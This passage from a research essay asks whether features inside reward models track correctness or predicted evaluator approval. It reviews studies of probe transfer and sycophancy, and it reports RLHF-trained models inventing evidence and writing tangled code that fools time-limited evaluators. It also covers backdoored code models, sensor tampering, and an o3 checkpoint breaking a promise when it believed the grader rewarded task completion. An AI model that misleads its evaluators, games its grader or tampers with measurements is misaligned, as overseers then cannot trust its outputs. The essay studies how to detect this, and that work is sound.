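The 98% figure is less useful for prediction than it sounds. A probe's score for an activation $x$ is $w^\top x$, so the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores across the test data. A probe trained in the test domain gets nearly everything right there, so a probe from another domain whose scores correlate with its scores will do well too. To calculate the measure for a new domain, researchers need a probe trained on labels from that domain. They have no such labels beyond the horizon, so they can't use the geometry to predict whether a feature will carry over.

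#### Erasing one kind of truth

Ying and colleagues also looked for the different directions by erasing information with LEACE, a technique that alters the activations so that no linear probe can use them to separate true from false statements of a chosen type. After erasing one type, they retrained a probe on each of the others. Each probe was still perfect on its own type but fell to chance on the erased one. On the remaining types, the probes worked in some cases and failed in others, which suggests that some directions separate true from false statements for a few types but not all.

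The researchers used a second procedure to separate directions that work across all domains from those that work in only one. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first of these general directions was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After they also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, probes trained on a single domain could still find directions that worked well in that domain but were close to chance elsewhere.

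A probe trained on checkable answers therefore probably combines general and specialised directions, and its accuracy on those answers doesn't show how much of each it contains. The spectrum could also include a direction that is shared by every subject people can check but fails on subjects they can't.

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to widen the gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The results may therefore not extend to reward models, which developers also train on preferences.

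#### A dispute about sycophancy

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) objects to reading failed transfer as a sign of separate mechanisms. Pandey compared attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in twelve language models. Between 40% and 87% of the heads most involved when a user states a false belief were also among those most involved in judging an isolated false statement. Probes trained on sycophancy using the shared heads transferred to false statements with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth, the smallest in the set.

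The two studies use different labels, which may explain part of the disagreement. Pandey's sycophancy examples contrast users who are wrong with users who are right, so the label marks whether a claim in the prompt is true, much as it does for an isolated statement. Ying and colleagues label whether the model abandoned its own answer. A network could easily represent a user's false claim in the same way as ordinary falsehood but represent abandoning its own answer differently. Pandey also found that agreement about opinions, where there is no fact to get wrong, involves many of the same heads but a nearly perpendicular direction. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that these heads don't carry a single all-purpose signal for agreement.

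### Transfer to harder questions

Some transfers fail even on very simple material. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of several small language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, so they classified true statements as false and false ones as true. A feature for whether the city is in the country, regardless of the "not", would behave like this. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement.

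Increasing the number of steps caused more lasting problems. One task was to judge claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. In arithmetic, probes trained on one operation did much worse on two, and those trained on two scored below 0.65 on three. Yet at layer 25 the probe for single-step arithmetic had an average AUC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities. Changing the subject reduced performance less than adding a step did, so a probe that works across many easy subjects may still fail on hard questions.

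Poor results on the harder statements may not reflect a flaw in the probes. Those statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the questions themselves. If a model can't count German cities, no probe will find the right count inside it. These explanations fit less well with what Canavan and colleagues found when they tested an easy-to-hard probe on factual accuracy and it tracked political leaning instead.

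The hard questions in these experiments are hard for the network, but people can still check the answers. They can count German cities with a map, and they can check any of the sums that Mallen and colleagues used. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on questions human experts can't answer aren't practical, because there would be no known answers to score against. Every published figure for easy-to-hard transfer must therefore come from questions whose answers somebody can check.

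Transfer tests are still good at exposing superficial features. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on a trivia dataset and tested them on two others. Ordinary probes classified answers as right or wrong, while a second set classified whether the word "True" or "False" after an answer was the right verdict. For the second set, they balanced the four combinations of right or wrong answer and "True" or "False", so that answer length, for instance, would not help by itself. The ordinary probes did better on the original dataset in two of the three models, but the balanced ones did better in five of the six transfer tests. The balanced probes transferred modestly, with AUCs between 0.68 and 0.74 on one new dataset and between 0.57 and 0.68 on the other.

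The balancing doesn't rule out length altogether. Suppose 60% of the short answers are right and 40% of the long ones. A probe that marks "True" as correct after a short answer and "False" as correct after a long one will be right 60% of the time. The probes that did best in this study were non-linear, so they could have combined the two cues in this way. A probe that used predicted approval instead of length in the same way would do much better, because approval and correctness agree on nearly all trivia.

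### Errors that human feedback encourages

The tests so far mostly use plain statements or short answers that were not optimised to persuade. Reward models score answers from networks in training, and that training can change which mistakes people make when they judge the answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this change in two tasks. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. Careful readers with no time limit had already determined the right answers to the questions, and a full set of tests had determined which programs were correct.

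Evaluators approved of more outputs after reinforcement learning, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for the reading task and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programming. A second reward model for the reading task, trained on general chat preferences, gave a similar rise, from 46.7% to 70.2%.

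The trained models misled people differently in the two tasks. On the reading questions, they invented evidence or chose it selectively, and made more consistent arguments. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read and that passed the three to five simple tests an evaluator typically tried.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe. The method did little better than chance on these programs, which came from ordinary reinforcement learning, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger.

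This is weak evidence that truth probes fail when it matters, though people sometimes cite it for that. The probe's training data consisted of the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no", and included no correct or incorrect programs. A direction learned from that contrast might detect a model that is knowingly misbehaving, but there is no reason to think the trained models knew their programs were wrong. A fairer test would train a correctness probe on outputs that the timed evaluators judged correctly, then check whether its predictions on the outputs they misjudged match the truth or the evaluators' judgments.

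### When stability can separate the two readings

In a reward model, the economy argument applies at least as well to predicted approval. Whether a reader would accept an answer is also a single property that the network can estimate for every answer, and training rewards it for doing so in every subject. A predicted-approval feature should therefore carry over from geography to chemistry, and it will match the truth in both as long as people judge both subjects well.

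The two features come apart when people judge one subject badly and researchers know how. Suppose we have 100 answers in each of three subjects, half of them right. Raters make no mistakes in geography or arithmetic. In statistics they are swayed by confidence: they approve of 30 confident wrong answers and reject 10 hesitant right ones. With perfect versions of each feature, we get:

| Subject | Correctness feature: match with truth | Correctness feature: match with ratings | Approval feature: match with truth | Approval feature: match with ratings |
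|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Statistics | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

If the researchers use ratings as their labels, the approval feature looks perfectly stable and the correctness feature seems to fail in statistics. They would wrongly keep the approval feature because it passed the stability test. To see the true pattern, they need someone to work out the right answers in statistics independently of the raters.

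Even then, accuracy could fall to 60% because the network is bad at statistics, which would make its correctness feature do badly there too. To tell the two cases apart, the researchers have to look at which answers the feature gets wrong. The approval feature gets all 40 of the misjudged answers wrong and the other 60 right. A weak correctness feature whose errors were unrelated to the raters' would get about 16 of the 40 wrong and 24 of the 60. So the test needs a prediction, based on a known bias, of which answers the feature will get wrong, and not just an average for each subject.

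Suppose instead that the raters' bias toward confident answers were equally strong in all three subjects. The approval feature would then match the truth 60% of the time in each subject, and so would a mediocre correctness feature. Comparing subjects would not distinguish the two features, because their error rates would not vary between subjects.

The figures from Wen and colleagues provide part of the profile researchers would need. On those outputs, a predicted-approval feature should accept about 65% of the wrong reading answers and 48% of the wrong programs, especially those that pass a few simple tests. A good correctness feature should accept few of the wrong answers or programs.

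The effect of raters' mistakes also depends on how easily a network can learn them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studies strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones, compares purely random mistakes with mistakes that the strong model can reproduce from its own features. It concludes that the structure of the mistakes, and not only their number, has a large effect. A rater's preference for confident prose is close to the worst case, because tone is easy to detect. In the paper's main experiments, the strongest models copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller models did, but the paper warns that superhuman models will probably be very good at imitating people.

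#### Probes that agree until the labels differ

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how two interpretations of a probe can fit the same data but differ on other data. A language model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the answer the task prescribes differ on rival trials but always match on ally trials, so a probe trained on ally trials could be detecting either one. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

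In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival, a final-layer probe trained on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials. It ranked them almost exactly backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu found two probes that were both 100% accurate on new ally trials, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same rival trials.

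The main experiments state the bit in the prompt, so the better probe may only be reading a copy of it. The probe also needed rival trials with true labels, which Jayabahu notes may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. A reward model's evaluators may likewise lack true labels for convincing mistakes they haven't noticed.

Some evidence suggests that networks represent truth and belief separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that separates false claims people believed in a given era from other false claims. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. If the truth probe were tracking whether *somebody* believes a claim, the two directions should have been more similar. But the truth probe could still be tracking what well-informed people accept today, since they know those old beliefs were false.

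#### The model's own verdict

A feature can also be stable because it tracks the model's own judgement of an answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected cases where a language model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or confidently rejected a right one. On these cases, directions learned from correctness labels often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. Lu tested mathematical reasoning, factual recall and two other benchmarks, and concluded that transfer alone does not show that a feature tracks objective correctness.

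A "correctness" probe on an ordinary language model can perhaps do no better than follow the model's own assessment of an answer, since a feature can't reflect knowledge that the network lacks. A reward model's assessment is its score, which is a prediction of approval. A probe that followed this score would be a predicted-approval feature, and it would work in every subject where approval tracks correctness.

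### Whether sycophantic examples reach past the horizon

Joint training looks like the most promising way around this problem because it includes sycophantic examples, in which someone's approval conflicts with the truth. A probe that classifies these examples correctly can't be tracking whether the *user* would be pleased, which rules out one of the most plausible alternative labels for the feature.

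The labels, however, came from questions with known answers. Ying and colleagues selected their sycophantic examples in two ways, by whether the model had been confident in its original answer and by whether that answer was correct according to the benchmark, and got much the same results. In both versions, the honest answer was usually one that the people who wrote the benchmark would accept, so "what the benchmark's writers would accept" fits the sycophantic examples as well as "correct" does. It also fits the examples about triangles and Frodo. We therefore still can't tell which description is right, as was the case with the stronger panel. Machine-checked labels wouldn't help, because they would only add more examples with checkable answers.

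Sycophantic examples also contain a cue that convincing mistakes usually lack. Each one includes a user's biography and stated opinion, so the prompt shows whose approval is at stake and what that person thinks. When a long proof has a flaw that no reader will find, nothing in the prompt indicates where approval and correctness differ. A jointly trained probe could learn to discount a user's stated opinion and still classify the flawed proof as correct.

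Before the sycophantic examples existed, a researcher with the five types of truth would have seen probes transfer very well, with no sign of trouble. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that are as varied as possible, but warn that "coverage is never guaranteed". Training always leaves out answers beyond the horizon, so the relevant evidence is how well probes did on domains they were not trained on. In this study, their scores ranged from 0.99, for transfer from definitions to empirical facts, down to about 0.55 for sycophantic lying, and even lower for the probe trained on inverted expectations.

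## Whether a feature's causal role can settle its name

A feature also has a causal role. The network computes it from earlier activity, and it affects later activity, perhaps including the score. If correctness and predicted approval have different causal roles, researchers could tell them apart by intervening on the network, even on answers where the two agree.

### Naming a feature by its place in a computation

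*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a formal version of this idea, called *causal abstraction*. Researchers propose a simple algorithm that they think the network carries out, and match each of its variables to a part of the network. They then change a variable in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the network. If both respond the same way to many such changes, that is evidence that the network carries out the algorithm, and each matched part can take its variable's name.

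Suppose a reward model estimates the probability $c$ that an answer is right, and the probability $n$ that evaluators would notice an error if there were one. If evaluators approve of every right answer and of every wrong answer whose error they miss, the probability of approval is

$$a = c + (1-c)(1-n).$$

On checkable answers $n = 1$, so $a = c$ and no number of labels on those answers can separate the two features. But forcing $n$ to 0 inside the network on a checkable wrong answer raises the approval feature $a$ from 0 to 1, while $c$ stays at 0. A researcher who had found both features without knowing which was which could name them from this result, with no labels on answers that people cannot check.

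The intervention breaks the tie because it adds an expectation that the labels don't contain, namely that a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether anybody will spot a flaw in it. The researcher still has to find and name $n$, but that should be easier than naming $c$, because others can observe whether a person has noticed an error.

A real reward model may not contain anything like $n$. It could compute a score directly from the wording of an answer. Researchers also need to limit how they match variables to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that any network fits any algorithm perfectly if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. A good fit is informative only if the matching is simple, for example one direction for each variable.

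### How SHIFT removed gender from a classifier

The best-known attempt to use causal role in this way is SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) for classifiers whose training labels fit both an intended signal and an unintended one. The paper mentions "desirable behavior" and "overseer approval" as such a pair, but its experiment uses profession and gender.

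The researchers trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%.

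To find out why, they estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy, using only the original biographies of male professors and female nurses. This gave 67 influential features. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most in the Pile, a large collection of general text, and looked at which words became more or less likely when they switched the feature off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, largely because those features seemed to be about gender. They set those 55 to zero and then, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same biographies.

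| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced labels instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

(The worst group is whichever of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses the classifier handles least well.)

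SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced labels, without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The researchers also used the balanced labels to choose the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Switching these off gave the same 88.5%, so human judgments were as useful as the labels for choosing features.

Causal role identified the 67 features, but people decided what each one was about, mostly from the text that activated it and the words it promoted. This is easy when the feature responds to "she". It would be harder to tell a correctness feature from a predicted-approval feature in a reward model, because both would raise the score and the same passages might activate both.

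A later critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, shows how easy the gender case was. Ten of the 55 features came from the point where the network has looked up each word but not yet combined it with others. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession. Deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies, without using an autoencoder, gave 93.7% for a classifier trained on an early layer and 86.5% for one trained on the layer SHIFT had used. SHIFT can still reveal an unintended signal that nobody suspected, whereas deleting words requires knowing which ones to delete. But no list of words separates correctness from approval, and according to the critique, no known research had tried to separate sycophancy from correctness in reward models.

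### Whether predicted approval is a contrived rival

In an online discussion of SHIFT, a reader objected that the feature names had depended on the missing data after all. The Pile presumably contains male nurses and female professors, so the researchers had named the features using text in which gender and profession are not perfectly correlated.

One of the method's inventors replied that the training biographies alone would probably have been enough, because a feature active only on female pronouns would have stood out there too. Those biographies could not rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns *only when they refer to a nurse*, but the inventor thought this too contrived to take seriously. The inventor accepted that such alternatives could be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour, but saw no fundamental reason why researchers would need examples on which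 the readings differ.

This reply is convincing for pronouns because the rival hypothesis adds a condition that the network doesn't need to compute for its task. But reward models are trained to predict approval, so that interpretation of a feature can't be dismissed on the same grounds.

A network does not need reward training to represent what somebody would think. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used linear probes on language models to read off what a protagonist believes and, separately, what an all-knowing observer believes. Accuracy varied between models and tasks, and was generally higher for the observer's beliefs. This makes a feature for "what a reader would believe" quite plausible in a reward model built on such a network. The network may also represent the facts and the reader's view of them in separate places, which would help anyone who hopes to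 intervene.

### Cameras and judges

SHIFT might work better when an obvious sign gives away the unintended signal. One of its inventors suggests *measurement tampering*, in which an AI makes the sensors report success without achieving it. In the SmartVault, a classifier that predicts what the camera will show must always use information about the camera, while one that detects the diamond itself does not. Researchers would only need to check whether a classifier's output depends on camera features, which they could name from everyday text about cameras. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) recommends this setting to people developing unsupervised techniques for reading a model's internals.

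In a reward model, the judge would take the place of the camera. If the score depends on who is judging, the model is presumably predicting that person's approval. Elle (2025) ran a similar test on seven open reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives*. Elle used the models to score each possible answer to opinion-survey questions, turned the scores into a distribution of opinions and compared it with the answers of different demographic groups. Elle then added prompts meant to steer the models towards a particular group's views, and found no evidence that the prompts could overcome the models' existing biases.

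These models may still track approval. The survey questions have no correct answers, so correctness can't explain the scores. Elle notes that developers generally train models towards a single "average" user. If every training example reflects the same imaginary judge, training can build that judge's tastes into the network's weights, and the network needs no feature for who is judging. The comparison with cameras fails here because tampering changes the camera from one case to the next, while the panel of annotators stays the same.

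A score that responds to people in the prompt isn't necessarily predicting a judge's approval either. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave identical responses systematically higher scores when the only change was a white or male attribute in the prompt. This is a bias, but the experiment varied a person in the prompt, not the judge. The right answer also sometimes depends on such details, as when a parent asks what dose of a medicine to give a child.

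A more direct test is to change the question. An answer is correct only in relation to a question, so a correctness feature has to depend on both. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that removing the problem statement hardly changed the scores of leading reward models, while altering the numbers in a solution or disrupting its reasoning changed them a lot. This result, which doesn't require labels, is evidence that the scores don't depend mainly on correctness. It isn't conclusive, because the problem can often be inferred from a worked solution.

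Researchers could apply the same test to a single feature by pairing one answer with different questions. If the feature stays high when the answer no longer fits the question, "correctness" is the wrong name. A drop would be less conclusive, because the feature could be tracking evaluators' approval, which also falls when an answer doesn't fit the question.

### Whether the network computes truth before approval

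The network might compute correctness and approval at different times. Christiano and colleagues considered using this difference to train an honest reporter for the SmartVault. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen later rips. If the predictor works out events in order, an honest reporter can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it. A human simulator, which reports what a viewer would believe, can report it only after the predictor has computed the rest of the video, because a viewer learns of the theft only from the rip.

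Developers could therefore let the reporter select which parts of the predictor's activity to read, and penalise it for all the computation needed to produce those parts. They would also penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read the raw inputs and repeat the predictor's computation itself.

Christiano and colleagues give the counterexample of a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. When the tampering happens, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that no viewer will believe the diamond was stolen. A dishonest reporter could look for any argument that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will think it is, and answer as soon as it found one. It would often finish before the honest reporter, so the penalty would favour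 it.

In a reward model, "early" means the first layers. Mallen and colleagues had some success reading the truth from earlier layers of models that then gave wrong answers. For convincing mistakes, however, the order could easily be reversed. Detecting a confident tone or a tidy layout takes little computation, while checking a long proof takes a great deal, if the network can do it at all. A preference for early features could then select the ones that track how an answer looks.

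### Telling mechanisms apart without naming them

The proposal to raise an alarm when a network reaches a familiar output for an unusual reason depends on being able to tell the unusual reason from the usual one. The hope behind the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* is that whenever two clearly different mechanisms can produce the same output, some efficient procedure can tell which of them did so on a given input.

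Its hardest example comes from number theory. The Fermat test for whether a number $n$ is prime picks a random smaller number $a$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves a remainder of $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. The number $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$ also passes for every $a$, but for a different reason. Subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. Numbers like this, called Carmichael numbers, are rare, so the test works well on random numbers. But someone who used it to search for a prime with an unusual extra property could find a Carmichael number instead, just as a search for high-scoring answers can find a convincing wrong one.

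Better tests can distinguish the two cases. For instance, $2^{140}$ leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and $67^2 = 4489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$. So 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561, while modulo an odd prime the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1. But the Fermat test doesn't obviously lead to this one, and mathematicians knew the Fermat test for many years before they had this one. Similarly, a network might learn a mechanism while its developers have no way to learn the test that would distinguish its cases.

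The post guesses that there is about a 20% chance that some precise version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no efficient test exists, interpretability doesn't help, because researchers could understand the network in every other respect and still be unable to say which mechanism produced a particular prediction.

Results on actual networks are mixed. Mallen and colleagues built an anomaly detector for their Alice-and-Bob models. They recorded probe outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far other examples departed from the usual pattern. To make sure the detector wasn't just responding to difficulty, they tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) later tested many different detectors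 on such models. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

A reward model would have no equivalent of Alice's hard questions. Researchers would need answers that evaluators can't check but that are known to have earned their scores in the normal way. Without them, an alarm might mean only that the answer was difficult.

### Attribution and patching in two reward models

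To name a feature by its role, researchers need a reliable way to measure that role. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapted the standard tools to reward models and compared two of them. The last hidden state, from which a reward model computes its score with the weights $w_r$, is a sum of contributions from the network's components. The score therefore divides exactly into one term for each component:

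$$r = w_r^\top h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\left(w_r^\top \text{attn}^{(\ell)} + w_r^\top \text{mlp}^{(\ell)}\right) + b_r.$$

The term $h_{\text{embed}}$ comes from the input words, $b_r$ is a constant, and each layer $\ell$ has an attention component and an MLP, which processes each token separately. *Attribution* measures the size of each term. *Patching* here means replacing a component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and recording how much the score changes.

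Nadaf ranked the 64 components of two reward models by each method and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

| Pair of answers tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

On the helpfulness pair, the MLP in Skywork's last layer had the largest attribution, 5.60 points of reward, while patching the MLP in the first layer had the largest effect, 30.31 points. According to Nadaf, parallel routes can make up for a late component, but nothing later can repair a change at the start. Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the exact figures could easily change. Still, researchers who started from "the components that matter most for the correctness score" could end up studying quite different parts of the network, depending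 on their method.

Even two interventions on the same feature can suggest different causal roles. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for patching (copying a component's value from one input to another) and ablation (switching a component off). Suppose a network accepts an answer if its total is above 0. A feature contributes 5 on a right answer and 0 on a wrong one, and the wrong answer's total is −3. Copying the feature's value from the right answer to the wrong one raises that total to 2, so the network accepts the wrong answer and the feature looks decisive. Switching the feature off on the wrong answer leaves the total at −3, so the feature looks irrelevant. The results differ because patching depends on the difference between the feature's values on two inputs, while ablation depends only on its value on one.

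A large effect may also have little to do with the feature's meaning. It can come from activating a dormant pathway, as in the GPT-2 patch described earlier, or simply from disturbing the network. As a control for the second possibility, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) suggests making an arbitrary change of the same size in the same place and checking how much of the effect this reproduces.

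Nadaf's experiments with named directions show why such controls matter. Nadaf derived directions for six concepts from contrasting examples, added each one to Skywork's activity in varying amounts and measured the score. The "confidence" direction raised the score by 0.77 per unit, and the "hedging" direction, which should be nearly its opposite, raised it by 0.71. When Nadaf compared actual answers, Skywork scored the more confident versions lower, but this test used only two pairs.

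For all six concepts, the effect was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine similarity between the direction and $w_r$. So the interventions mostly measured that similarity, which Nadaf had already calculated, and they provide little evidence that the names are right. An experiment closer to SHIFT would break the score down into sparse autoencoder features and identify which ones contribute most. Nadaf's library supports this, and the paper lists it as the next priority.

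### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can also intervene on what a model believes, in the limited sense of the information it acts on. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) do this to test whether a language model is trying to satisfy its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that does what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

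They do this by fine-tuning the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, written as though some claim were true. The documents describe what people or graders prefer but not how AI models behave, so that the model can't simply copy the behaviour.

In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about one authority at a time. This failed because a belief about one authority could change what the model believed about another, which they call *belief transfer*. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake.

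They therefore made the documents contrastive. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style $f$ and the developers prefer the alternative, and a second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy uses $f$, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{developers don't}) - R(\text{developers prefer } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models across four sets of coding tasks. For the user-pleasing model, it gave the wrong answer on three of the four sets when the grader was the rival authority. They attribute this mainly to that model's weaker training.

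They then applied it to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, but 9% of the time when they said the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

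This is the best demonstration so far that an intervention can separate what the grader approves of from what we intended on tasks where the two normally agree. But it tests *policies*, models that act, and measures their behavior. A reward model's score is supposed to follow evaluators' preferences, so the same shift in its scores would show only that its training had worked. Researchers would have to measure the shift in a feature instead.

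### What a version for reward-model features would need

To test a "correctness" feature, researchers could vary the facts and the evaluators' opinions independently. Suppose they invent an enzyme and a claim about it, and write four sets of documents. In two sets the claim is true and in two it is false, and in one of each pair the evaluators accept it and in the other they reject it. They implant each set in a separate copy of the model and measure the feature on an answer that makes the claim. If the model absorbs the documents fully, the candidate features should behave like this:

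| What the documents say | Correctness feature | Feature for these evaluators' approval | Feature for polished prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and evaluators accept it | High | High | No change |
| True, but evaluators reject it | High | Low | No change |
| False, but evaluators accept it | Low | High | No change |
| False, and evaluators reject it | Low | Low | No change |

A feature that ignores the evaluators' opinions could be tracking correctness or prose that the average evaluator likes. Elle's result might lead someone to confuse the two. Varying the facts as well as the opinions guards against this, because only a feature that tracks correctness should respond when the facts change. The researchers made up the facts, so they don't need anyone to judge a difficult answer.

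The documents work by training a model to predict the next word, but a reward model outputs a single score instead of word predictions. Researchers would probably have to train the underlying language model on the documents first, then repeat the reward training for each copy. That training could move the feature, so they would have to find it again in every copy by the same procedure. They would also need to check that each copy had learned both the facts and the opinions, and hadn't inferred one from the other.

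The method would also need to be validated. Researchers could train one reward model on an answer key and another on judgments from raters with a planted bias, then check whether the method gives different results for the two models' features. Højmark and colleagues warn that finding no effect on a new model may mean only that the documents were badly designed. They also had trouble getting models to use the implanted information in more complex tasks, and a correctness feature would be most useful for long technical answers.

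If all of this worked and the feature followed the facts in every case, researchers could conclude that it doesn't track polished prose or the approval of the evaluators in the documents. They could also check the second conclusion outside the experiment. They can't look up whether a very long proof is valid, but they can always ask evaluators whether they accept it. If the feature often differs from those verdicts beyond the horizon, it doesn't predict them well, although this doesn't show that the feature is correct.

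A feature that represents what a *better-informed* reader would accept would pass both tests. The documents establish that a claim is true by having knowledgeable authors assert it, so this feature would follow the facts in all four cases. The documents also state the answer, so the model doesn't have to work it out. With a proof that nobody can check, the model would have to find the flaw itself, and a feature that reliably follows stated facts might still miss it.

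This rival matters only if the imagined reader has some limitation, because a reader who never made a mistake would accept exactly the correct answers. Researchers can test for a limitation they can describe. For example, they could look for the part of the network that represents whether a reader would miss a subtle sign error, change it as they would change $n$, and see whether the "correctness" feature changes. They can't do this for a limitation that nobody has thought of, or for one that is built into the network's weights but not represented separately.

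## What stronger checks and a lower standard of proof would change

After all these tests, a "correctness" feature might still track what a well-informed but fallible judge would accept. How much that matters depends on how far people can extend what evaluators are able to check, and on how sure they need to be of a label before using it.

### Verdicts that ordinary raters could not give

The horizon can move, and in mathematics Lean has moved it a long way. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a small program, the *kernel*, can check every step. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes its author's sixty-page manuscript, which a reviewer could not settle. Rebuilding the argument in Lean, as the reviewer suggested, required stating one step as a separate claim, and it then became clear that the manuscript had never proved it. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a genuine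 gap in a published proof, which came to light when AI agents formalised an Erdős–Graham result. Lean can also check a proof before any human has written it out, as happened in November 2026 when it accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Similarly, a full set of tests exposed the wrong programs that people had accepted in the experiment that gave them ten minutes to judge each one. Waiting settles other questions, such as whether a forecast comes true, and experts given a month can find errors that a rater would miss in three minutes. All of these sources supply cases, normally missing from checkable examples, where the raters' approval differs from an independent verdict.

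### A test on misjudged proofs

Suppose researchers have found a feature in a reward model that separates good proofs from bad ones on ordinary examples, and they want to call it "correctness". They collect 300 proofs that raters have judged, deliberately including many that the raters got wrong, and settle each one with a proof checker. Then they record how often the feature is high. The numbers here are invented:

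| | Checker: proof is valid | Checker: proof is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Raters accepted it | High on 90 of 100 | High on 12 of 60 |
| Raters rejected it | High on 30 of 40 | High on 8 of 100 |

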